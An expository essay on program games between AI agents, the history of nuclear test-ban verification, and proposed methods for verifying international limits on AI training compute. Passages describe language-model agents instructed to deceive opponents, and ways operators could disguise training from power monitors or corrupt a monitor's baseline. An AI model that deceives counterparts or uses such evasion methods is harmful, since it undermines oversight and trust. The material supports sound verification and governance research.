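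In 2014, Barasz and colleagues proposed a less obvious version, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, although the reasoning looks circular because each must work out what the other will prove. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs find a proof and cooperate.

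Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works when each program checks only proofs up to a certain length. The two limits can differ, as long as both are large enough. But if each program instead defects when it finds a proof that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise, the same argument leads both to defect.

Programs of different designs can often cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating program and two proof-based programs cooperate with each other. A stricter proof-based program also requires its opponent to be sufficiently likely to defect against unconditional defectors. The simulating program sometimes cooperates with unconditional defectors, so it may not meet this requirement, and cooperation can fail.

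### Improving a game without agreeing how it would end

Since many equilibria are possible, each player may hold out for the one they prefer. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy in 2022, the safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if the players can be confident of the improvement without agreeing on how the original game would have ended.

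Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, gave an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve, and both suffer badly if both dare. In their version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second nothing. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so nobody expects a concession, but conceding would create 8 units of payoff that the players could share.

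Before playing, the two players sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the agreement determines what they then do. The table lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| What they write | Original game | Under the agreement | What the agreement dictates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
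| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Each payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This leaves the strategic problem unchanged, since any gamble worth taking in the original game is still worth taking in the new one. Each player can therefore expect both of them to write down what they would otherwise have done, and every outcome is at least as good for both as it was before. Both players can sign even if each is sure the other would have swerved.

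The argument depends on people playing games with the same structure in the same way. This is a reasonable assumption for players who maximise expected payoff, but human beings might dare more often if a collision lowered their payoff by 2 instead of 9. The agreement also has to be enforceable, and program games might provide a way to enforce it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that "renegotiate", replacing a clash between the players' default choices with an outcome better for both. But there may be several such outcomes, and the players can disagree about which to choose.

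### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, research on program games was mostly theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand the programs that play these games. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

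The payoff table gives a rough idea of whether 84.2% accuracy is good enough. Suppose a reader cooperates when it judges the other program cooperative, and is right with probability *a*. A cooperative program gets 3*a* on average, while a defecting one gets 5 − 4*a*. Cooperating does better when *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 84.2%, a cooperator would get 2.53 and a defector 1.63. But these strategies weren't written to mislead a reader. Accuracy would probably be lower against programs written to look cooperative, which matter most. Better models may improve both at judging programs and at writing deceptive ones.

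In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches and could read the opponent's previous program before each new match. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much better than those opponents. Programs that inspected the opponent's code were most common in the first match. After that, agents relied more on the record of past play, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. It is therefore hard to say how much of their cooperation came from reading each other's code and how much from repeated play.

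Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to model how a mixed population would evolve if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the pure score-maximisers displaced both types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not converge on cooperation.

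Other researchers have replaced code with ordinary language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in prose for a language model to interpret, which avoids the problem of stray spaces. The models in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) negotiate contracts before they play. Software enforces the terms in some versions, and in another a judge interprets a contract written in natural language. Writing agreements in prose is easier, but it brings back the ambiguity and the outside judge that program games were meant to avoid.

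### Threats and the rush to commit

A player who can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems treats credible commitment as important because it allows both. In ordinary Chicken, a player can publish a program that always dares. An opponent who reads it does best to swerve, which gives the opponent 1 and the first player 5. Each side therefore wants to publish first, and if both publish this program at once, each loses 9.

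In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) tentatively argued that agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences have an incentive to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully about what to commit to, and that the results could be disastrous. A very capable system might see the danger and avoid it, but skill at solving problems doesn't by itself imply skill at this kind of bargaining.

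Proposed solutions have been shaky. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system could resist pressure from a rival by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

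Safe Pareto improvements could also limit the damage. Under Sauerberg and Oesterheld's agreement, two players who both insist on daring lose 2 each instead of 9. The players would still have a reason to race, since whoever commits first gets 5 while the other gets 3, and the agreement works because it preserves the original incentives. They would also have to sign it before either had committed to refusing.

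### Opaque systems and secrets

The programs in these models are short, but the most capable AI systems are neural networks containing billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Cooper and colleagues doubt that a program could prove much about such a system. They favour simulation partly because it requires only running the opponent. Simulation still takes computing power, as well as a copy of the opponent's model and the inputs it will face, which a company is unlikely to give a competitor.

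A company can keep its model private and let its rival read only a short program that decides the disputed matter, as the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments did. This works only for actions the program controls. If the program limits one training run, the company can still start another elsewhere, so its rival needs a way to detect that.

Partial knowledge may also be enough. Oesterheld told Filan that two players might know each other's instructions to a language model without knowing the model's weights. He has also studied agents that learn only how similar they are to their opponents. In some cases this limited information produces only good equilibria, whereas full transparency also permits many bad ones.

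Showing code can also put its owner at a disadvantage. Oesterheld gave the example of trading firms, which don't want rivals to know how their algorithms work. A program may also reveal its owner's private information, such as the lowest price the owner would accept. To address this, Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton have studied conditional disclosure, in which a player's program can reveal private information on condition that the other side's program makes a suitable commitment in return. Neither side then has to go first and risk exploitation. Cryptographic proofs could reduce disclosure further by showing that a program has a certain property without revealing its code.

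## Detecting nuclear tests before and after the test ban

A state cannot control what its rival does elsewhere, so it needs outside evidence that the rival is keeping an agreement. Detecting nuclear tests is the best-documented precedent for gathering such evidence. Testing was a structural problem because one country could achieve little by stopping alone. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and invited the United States to join, but the Reagan administration declined, and Soviet tests resumed. A ban had to bind both sides, and each wanted to be sure it could detect cheating by the other.

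### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In the 1950s, public fear of radioactive fallout pushed the American and Soviet governments towards a test ban. The United States wanted a monitoring system before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union wanted a commitment first because it believed inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. The two governments eventually let scientists study how to detect nuclear tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes what followed.

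The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The scientists soon agreed that they could detect explosions in the atmosphere and the ocean. Underground explosions were harder to detect, because at sufficient depth their only distant trace is a seismic wave, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts planned to tell the two apart by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should first move it down at some of them.

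The delegations had data from a single contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land posts, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, and the conference recommended a system based on his plan. The conference did not settle who would decide when to inspect events the system could not identify. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviet side wanted a commission in which each member had a veto.

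The technical consensus lasted less than five months. In January 1959, American officials reported that new tests in Nevada had changed their estimates, and that the Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, theorized that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity, which would reduce the shaking of the surrounding rock, perhaps by a factor of 300. An official panel put the factor at about ten. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

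### Project Vela and the inspection quota

That panel also recommended a large research programme, which became Project Vela, run by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Vela began in 1959, four years before the first test-ban treaty. Sandia Lab News (2023), the newspaper of an American weapons laboratory that worked on Vela's satellites, also gives 1959 as the starting date. The first pair of satellites went up on 16 October 1963, less than a week after the treaty took effect. Although the research began before the treaty, governments had been negotiating since 1958, and Vela addressed a problem that their negotiators had identified.

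American support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. The panel requested about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and the government spent about that much. Vela's roughly 125 standard stations also recorded earthquakes around the world, which helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics.

The results affected the negotiations too. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and only 10 to 15 events of that size were likely to remain unidentified. In the summer of 1962, TIME reported that Kennedy had called officials to the White House to reconsider the American position, a month after ARPA announced easier ways to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The United States had been asking for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but by the end of 1962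 it was ready to accept 8 to 10.

Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections. Accounts of the final gap between the two sides differ. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on AI verification for the magazine War on the Rocks, gives it as seven inspections versus three. Richards and Zavales instead give seven and three as the numbers of automatic seismic stations that each side would accept in the Soviet Union.

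As a rough calculation, suppose that 12 suspicious events occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test. Three inspections would have a 25% chance of catching it, and seven would have a 58% chance. In the first section's payoff table, a government is deterred from cheating if the chance of detection is at least one half, so seven inspections would be enough and three would not. But a country developing a new weapon might need several tests. If three of the 12 events were secret tests, three inspections would have a 62% chance of finding at least one. Whether three inspections were enough depended on how much a government feared a single undetected test, which seismic research couldn't determine.

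The US Senate would probably have rejected a comprehensive ban anyway. In July 1963 the two sides settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contained no verification provisions, because each side assumed it could monitor the other from outside its territory. Fallout dropped sharply, but the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

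First motion had turned out to be unreliable, because background noise often hides it. The method that the negotiators lacked appeared in the same year, 1963, when James Brune and others found that earthquakes generate much stronger surface waves (waves that travel along the ground) than explosions do. In data from Nevada, an earthquake's surface waves were about six times as large (0.8 units of magnitude) as those of an explosion whose deep waves were equally strong.

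Richards and Zavales concluded that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the capability Washington wanted in 1963. They also found that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would have been about ten times more sensitive than that. These are judgements made with hindsight, and seismologists made much of their progress by monitoring the underground tests that a complete ban would have prevented.

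### From magnitude to yield

Detecting an explosion is a separate problem from measuring its yield, the energy it releases. Seismologists first average the size of the waves recorded at many stations to get a magnitude, *m*. They then convert it to a yield, *Y*, in kilotons, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

*m* = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *Y*.

For the Nevada test site, a 1981 study found *A* = 3.92 and *B* = 0.81, so a magnitude of 4.75 gives log₁₀ *Y* = 0.83/0.81 ≈ 1.02, or about 10 kilotons. For the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, a 1992 study found *A* = 4.45 and *B* = 0.75. The same magnitude there gives log₁₀ *Y* = 0.4, or 2.5 kilotons. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, so a Nevada explosion produces a smaller magnitude at distant stations than a Soviet one of the same yield.

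In 1960, American officials proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which they thought corresponded to about 19 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold but not the inspections that came with it. The ban would have limited Soviet tests in Kazakhstan to about a quarter of the yield allowed in Nevada, but neither side seems to have known this.

Even the right formula leaves some error. If the measured magnitude of a test in Kazakhstan is off by 0.1, the estimated yield is off by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.75), or about 1.36. With an estimate of 150 kilotons, the true yield could then be anywhere from 110 to 204 kilotons.

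That range mattered because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the origin of that limit. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Washington told the delegation that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor any of the three limits.

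In the 1980s the US government called Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit "likely". By the formulas above, a Soviet test exactly at the limit would have a magnitude of about 6.1, which an analyst using the Nevada formula would read as nearly 470 kilotons. American seismologists had known about this bias since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula would have put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine found that a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit after the best available correction, but no more than would be expected from random error if every test had been legal.

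Under the treaty, the two sides were to exchange the yields of selected tests on ratification, so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's sites. The United States didn't ratify, partly because senators doubted the yield estimates, and the exchange didn't happen until June 1988. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that favoured a test ban, so this account comes from one side of the dispute. On the other side, *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, describes distant seismic methods as too inaccurate for effective verification.

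### Joint measurements and the 1996 treaty

Scientists kept working together while governments argued. The Group of Scientific Experts, which began meeting in Geneva in 1976 under the main disarmament conference, spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring system that a comprehensive treaty would need. In 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place seismic stations near US and Soviet test sites. The agreement gave a private group a kind of access that the two governments had failed to agree on in 1963.

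In 1988, the governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American method, CORRTEX, tracked the shock wave through the rock near the bomb. A larger explosion drives a faster initial shock wave, so the yield can be calculated from the wave's speed. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, described such methods as more intrusive than seismology because they require equipment at the site. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used seismology alone, with formulas derived beforehand, and estimated the Soviet explosion of 14 September 1988 at 113 kilotons. In 1990, the Senate approved the threshold treaty with new verification rules.

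The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. Its seismic network has 170 stations, as many as a design discussed in Geneva in 1960. Fifty stations send data continuously and 120 send them on request. Other instruments detect sound in air and water or sample for radioactive particles. The seismic network can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the yield formulas hold for explosions that small, that magnitude corresponds to about 25 tons of TNT in Kazakhstan or 150 tons in Nevada.

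The network was partly running in 1995, before negotiators had finished the treaty's text. It still operates today, although the treaty has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. On-site inspections, the main point of disagreement in 1963, cannot start until those states ratify.

### Access that reassures and exposes

Soviet leaders objected to inspections because they expected the inspectors to spy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) develops a general theory of this problem. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one state that the other is complying, but it may also reveal how to attack the state being monitored. If no level of access is both reassuring and safe, the two states won't make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

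Their model first considers a deal that a state monitors from outside, with satellites and spies. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the other state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that fails. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the cheater gains by arming successfully, and *k* is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.1, *S* is 2, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2, the monitoring state must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If *G* doubles to 20, it must detect at least eight in nine.

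Inspectors can raise τ when outside monitoring is not enough. But if they also learn enough to give their own government a military advantage, that government may prefer to break the deal. Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in several cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspections would expose how small its stocks of war material were. In the 1990s, inspectors in Iraq needed to search palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

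Engineering helped in the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

Coe and Vaynman treat domestic politics as secondary. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off rules out inspections strict enough to satisfy them. This explanation fits 1963 better than the decades that followed. According to Richards and Zavales, outside monitoring was good enough by the late 1960s for the ban the United States had wanted, yet a comprehensive treaty took almost thirty more years. Van der Vink and Paine blamed American administrations that wanted to keep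 testing new weapons. In her 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that changes of leadership and social unrest create uncertainty that can make rivals more willing to sign agreements.

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how deeply each is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must monitor a technology more closely when its uses are hard to tell apart, and monitoring is more dangerous when the technology is widely integrated, because inspectors also see much that is unrelated to it.

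| | Specialised uses | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few technical barriers to a deal | Aircraft, warships: deals with limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: deals with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe called the last combination a "dead zone". They did not claim that technology alone decides the outcome, and they classified each case based on their own reading of it.

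### Where the analogy with AI holds

Daley places the data centres that train advanced AI between these categories. They are large, use a lot of power and rely on specialised chips, so outsiders can find them. But the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research and military intelligence, and a monitor checking what they compute may learn about all three.

Daley considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain amount of computation. He argues that progress on one verification problem could make another worse. Better analysis would make undeclared runs easier to detect, but it would also expose more secrets in the data each side provides. Even a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Each side would therefore restrict its data, which would leave more uncertainty.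 Domestic opponents would cite that uncertainty to demand closer monitoring, which would increase the fear of spying.

Daley's argument is a conjecture from history, and the test ban partly contradicts it. Better seismology reduced the number of inspections the United States wanted, because seismometers could work from outside Soviet territory. Seismic waves also reveal little beyond the location and size of an explosion. Daley's cycle is likely when the evidence of compliance comes from inside a secret facility, as it would for AI. He proposes separating that evidence from everything else and letting the inspected party check what the monitors collected and kept, much as the missile sensor did. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work for data centres against a hostile state. Checks on AI data centres are still at an early stage.

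The politics of adequate verification applies more easily to AI. Opponents of an AI agreement could treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is impossible, as critics did with underground cavities in 1959. Joint testing could also begin before a treaty, though Daley thinks AI developers cannot wait the two decades the Group of Scientific Experts took.

Nuclear tests and AI training are less comparable in how they are measured. Once seismologists had calibrated a test site, the relation between seismic magnitude and explosive yield stayed the same. Better algorithms can make a model more capable with the same amount of computing, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to keep revising its computing threshold. A model can also gain abilities after training if it uses more computing power to answer each question.

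Rivals in AI may also have different incentives from nuclear rivals. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on a rough balance, in which each side accepted that the other could destroy it. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival advance warning. Late detection also does more harm with AI. When seismologists reported a nuclear test after it happened, the other side could still have time to respond, because one test seldom changed the military balance. If a prohibited AI model is detected only after a laboratory has trained it and copied it elsewhere, it may be too late to contain it.

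## Checking what a data centre computes

Suppose two rival states agree not to train AI models above a certain size. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft of such a deal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

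Each state would need evidence that the other has no undeclared chips, uses its declared chips only for the work it declares, and keeps every declared run within the limit. Declarations alone are weak evidence. The UN's scientific advisers concluded in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that developers' reports about their own systems cannot replace outside checks.

Outside checks are hard because the verifier doesn't control the machine. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, contrasted this with ordinary computer science, where developers test systems they fully control. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

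### From Shavit's scheme to six layers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the scheme that much of this research builds on. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain to stop anyone from collecting a large number of untracked chips.

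The parts depend on one another. A snapshot shows that a chip held certain weights at a certain time, and the training records show whether a permitted run produced them. Inspectors can't use either on a chip they don't know about. Shavit wanted the scheme to leave consumer devices alone and keep developers' models, data and settings private. He also reduced it to narrower technical problems, including a new version of proof of learning, which means proving that a particular training process produced a particular set of weights.

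*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, added sources of evidence outside the chip. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and describes six layers of verification.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Needs chips that both sides can trust |
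| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use, to compare with declared work | Needs methods that researchers haven't yet developed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
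| National intelligence | Evidence that a state gathers on its own | Hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. Imperfect layers can also be useful in combination. Suppose three layers each have a 40% chance of exposing a violation and fail independently. The chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. That is above the one-half needed for deterrence in the first section's payoff table, although no single layer reaches it. But if the layers always fail together because of a shared weakness, such as a dishonest supplier, the chance is only 40%.

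The six layers are so far mostly a design on paper. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until substantial research has been done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation. Baker and colleagues also warned that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, and wanted several parties to approve any enforcement action.

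*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into three complementary approaches: oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic methods under proof, and chips and sensors under infrastructure. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November 2026, and the twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars. They treat turning broad goals into concrete claims as a separate task, and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing. The paper is evidence that researchers on both sides can agree on how to organise the problem, though this falls far short of agreement between their governments.

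### Finding undeclared chips

Newly made chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. A state could then hide only chips made before the agreement began.

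Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI computing, has identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. The rest are not necessarily in secret locations, because Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are about 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million belonging to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

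Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Whether that is good enough depends on the limit in the agreement. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The table extends this calculation to larger clusters, assuming the chips stay equally efficient, and gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each size is to find.

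| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Becoming quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A site too small for satellites to find reliably could exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in days or weeks. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for larger projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit.

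A higher limit would be easier to police, but the parties would have to lower it as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as limits fall, the search for hidden sites will become unworkable before the other controls do. To slow the improvement in algorithms, MIRI's draft also bans some research on more efficient training. This ban is one of the draft's most controversial provisions.

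People may report data centres that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues propose that governments examine sales records, interview data centre technicians, allow inspections at short notice and require owners to report clusters of more than 16 H100s. Staff at a secret site might also report it. If 200 people know about the site, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In practice, a government would choose people it trusted and could threaten their families, so the chance that nobody reports the site could be much higher.

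### Reading a chip's power supply

Once a site has been declared, a verifier can check what its chips are doing. Power sensing can help distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The current a chip draws changes as it works, which alters the magnetic field around its power cable. A Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around the cable, measures these changes without reading the chip's data.

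Measurements of training and inference differ because training involves more stages. In inference, information passes forward through the model to produce an answer. A training step starts with a similar forward pass, then runs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the chip briefly does less arithmetic and draws less power. This pattern is the most recognisable sign of training.

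For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models, in training and in inference, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They trained a classifier on these recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing, and it was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Sampling the signal 256 times less often made little difference, so a monitor may not need the fastest sensors.

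Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four methods of disguising training as inference. They trained the classifier on three and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time, but the other only 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule that flags the drop in power during an update raised that figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. Gargiulo and Kulp did not claim to have covered everything a determined opponent might try.

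A verifier can also detect cheating without examples of it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. He recorded the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip most often used for AI, for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or doing inference. He fitted the monitor to the idle and inference recordings alone. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

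If a data centre had 10,000 chips, each with a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many monitors raised alarms together, since a large training run occupies many chips at once. This would filter out isolated errors, but monitors on chips running the same permitted software might all raise false alarms at the same time.

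The monitor also depends on its reference recording. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the mistake was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and miss it later, with no alarms during declared work to reveal the problem. Whoever controls the recording therefore affects everything the monitor reports afterwards, so inspectors would need an independent way to confirm what the chip was doing while it was made.

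Kimpson's test treats all training as forbidden. An agreement like MIRI's would permit smaller runs, so the monitor would have to distinguish permitted training from a run above the limit. Both may repeat the same steps for different lengths of time. In that case, power sensing could show that training was under way, but measuring the size of the run would require other evidence.

Both experiments were also much smaller in scale than a working data centre, measuring current at the level of a single GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp's largest model had 21 billion weights, small enough to run on one chip, whereas developers spread the largest models over thousands. Gargiulo and Kulp also noted that an outside probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably the continuous presence of inspectors. Its advantage over a chip's own power readings is that the operator's software does not produce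 the data.

### Watching the network

Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data. Scher and colleagues explain that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. An agreement could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but still allow the chips to be used for answering users. The restriction would require little analysis of anyone's data, but it would also prevent permitted training on those chips, and it would work less well if researchers learned to train models over slower connections.

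A network tap, a device that copies or records the traffic on the link between chips, provides more detail. Inspectors can compare this traffic with the work the operator declared. However, the traffic may contain a company's model and its users' messages, so inspectors should not simply take the copies away.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a possible solution in which taps record evidence of the traffic and the operator stores the traffic in full. The verifier receives only a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if the operator altered the stored data. Later, the verifier chooses a random part of the data, and the operator has to enter it into a secure environment, which checks it and releases an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. A comment in the discussion of the design adds that the operator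 should be unable to predict which link the verifier will sample, or when.

Most parts of the system don't have to be trusted by both sides. It relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical surveillance, with simple analogue components that either side can inspect. Cryptographic proofs could later replace the repeated calculations if they become fast enough. The system is still a design. Its central task is to show from the traffic that a cluster did the claimed work and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Checks on inference may be ready before checks on training.

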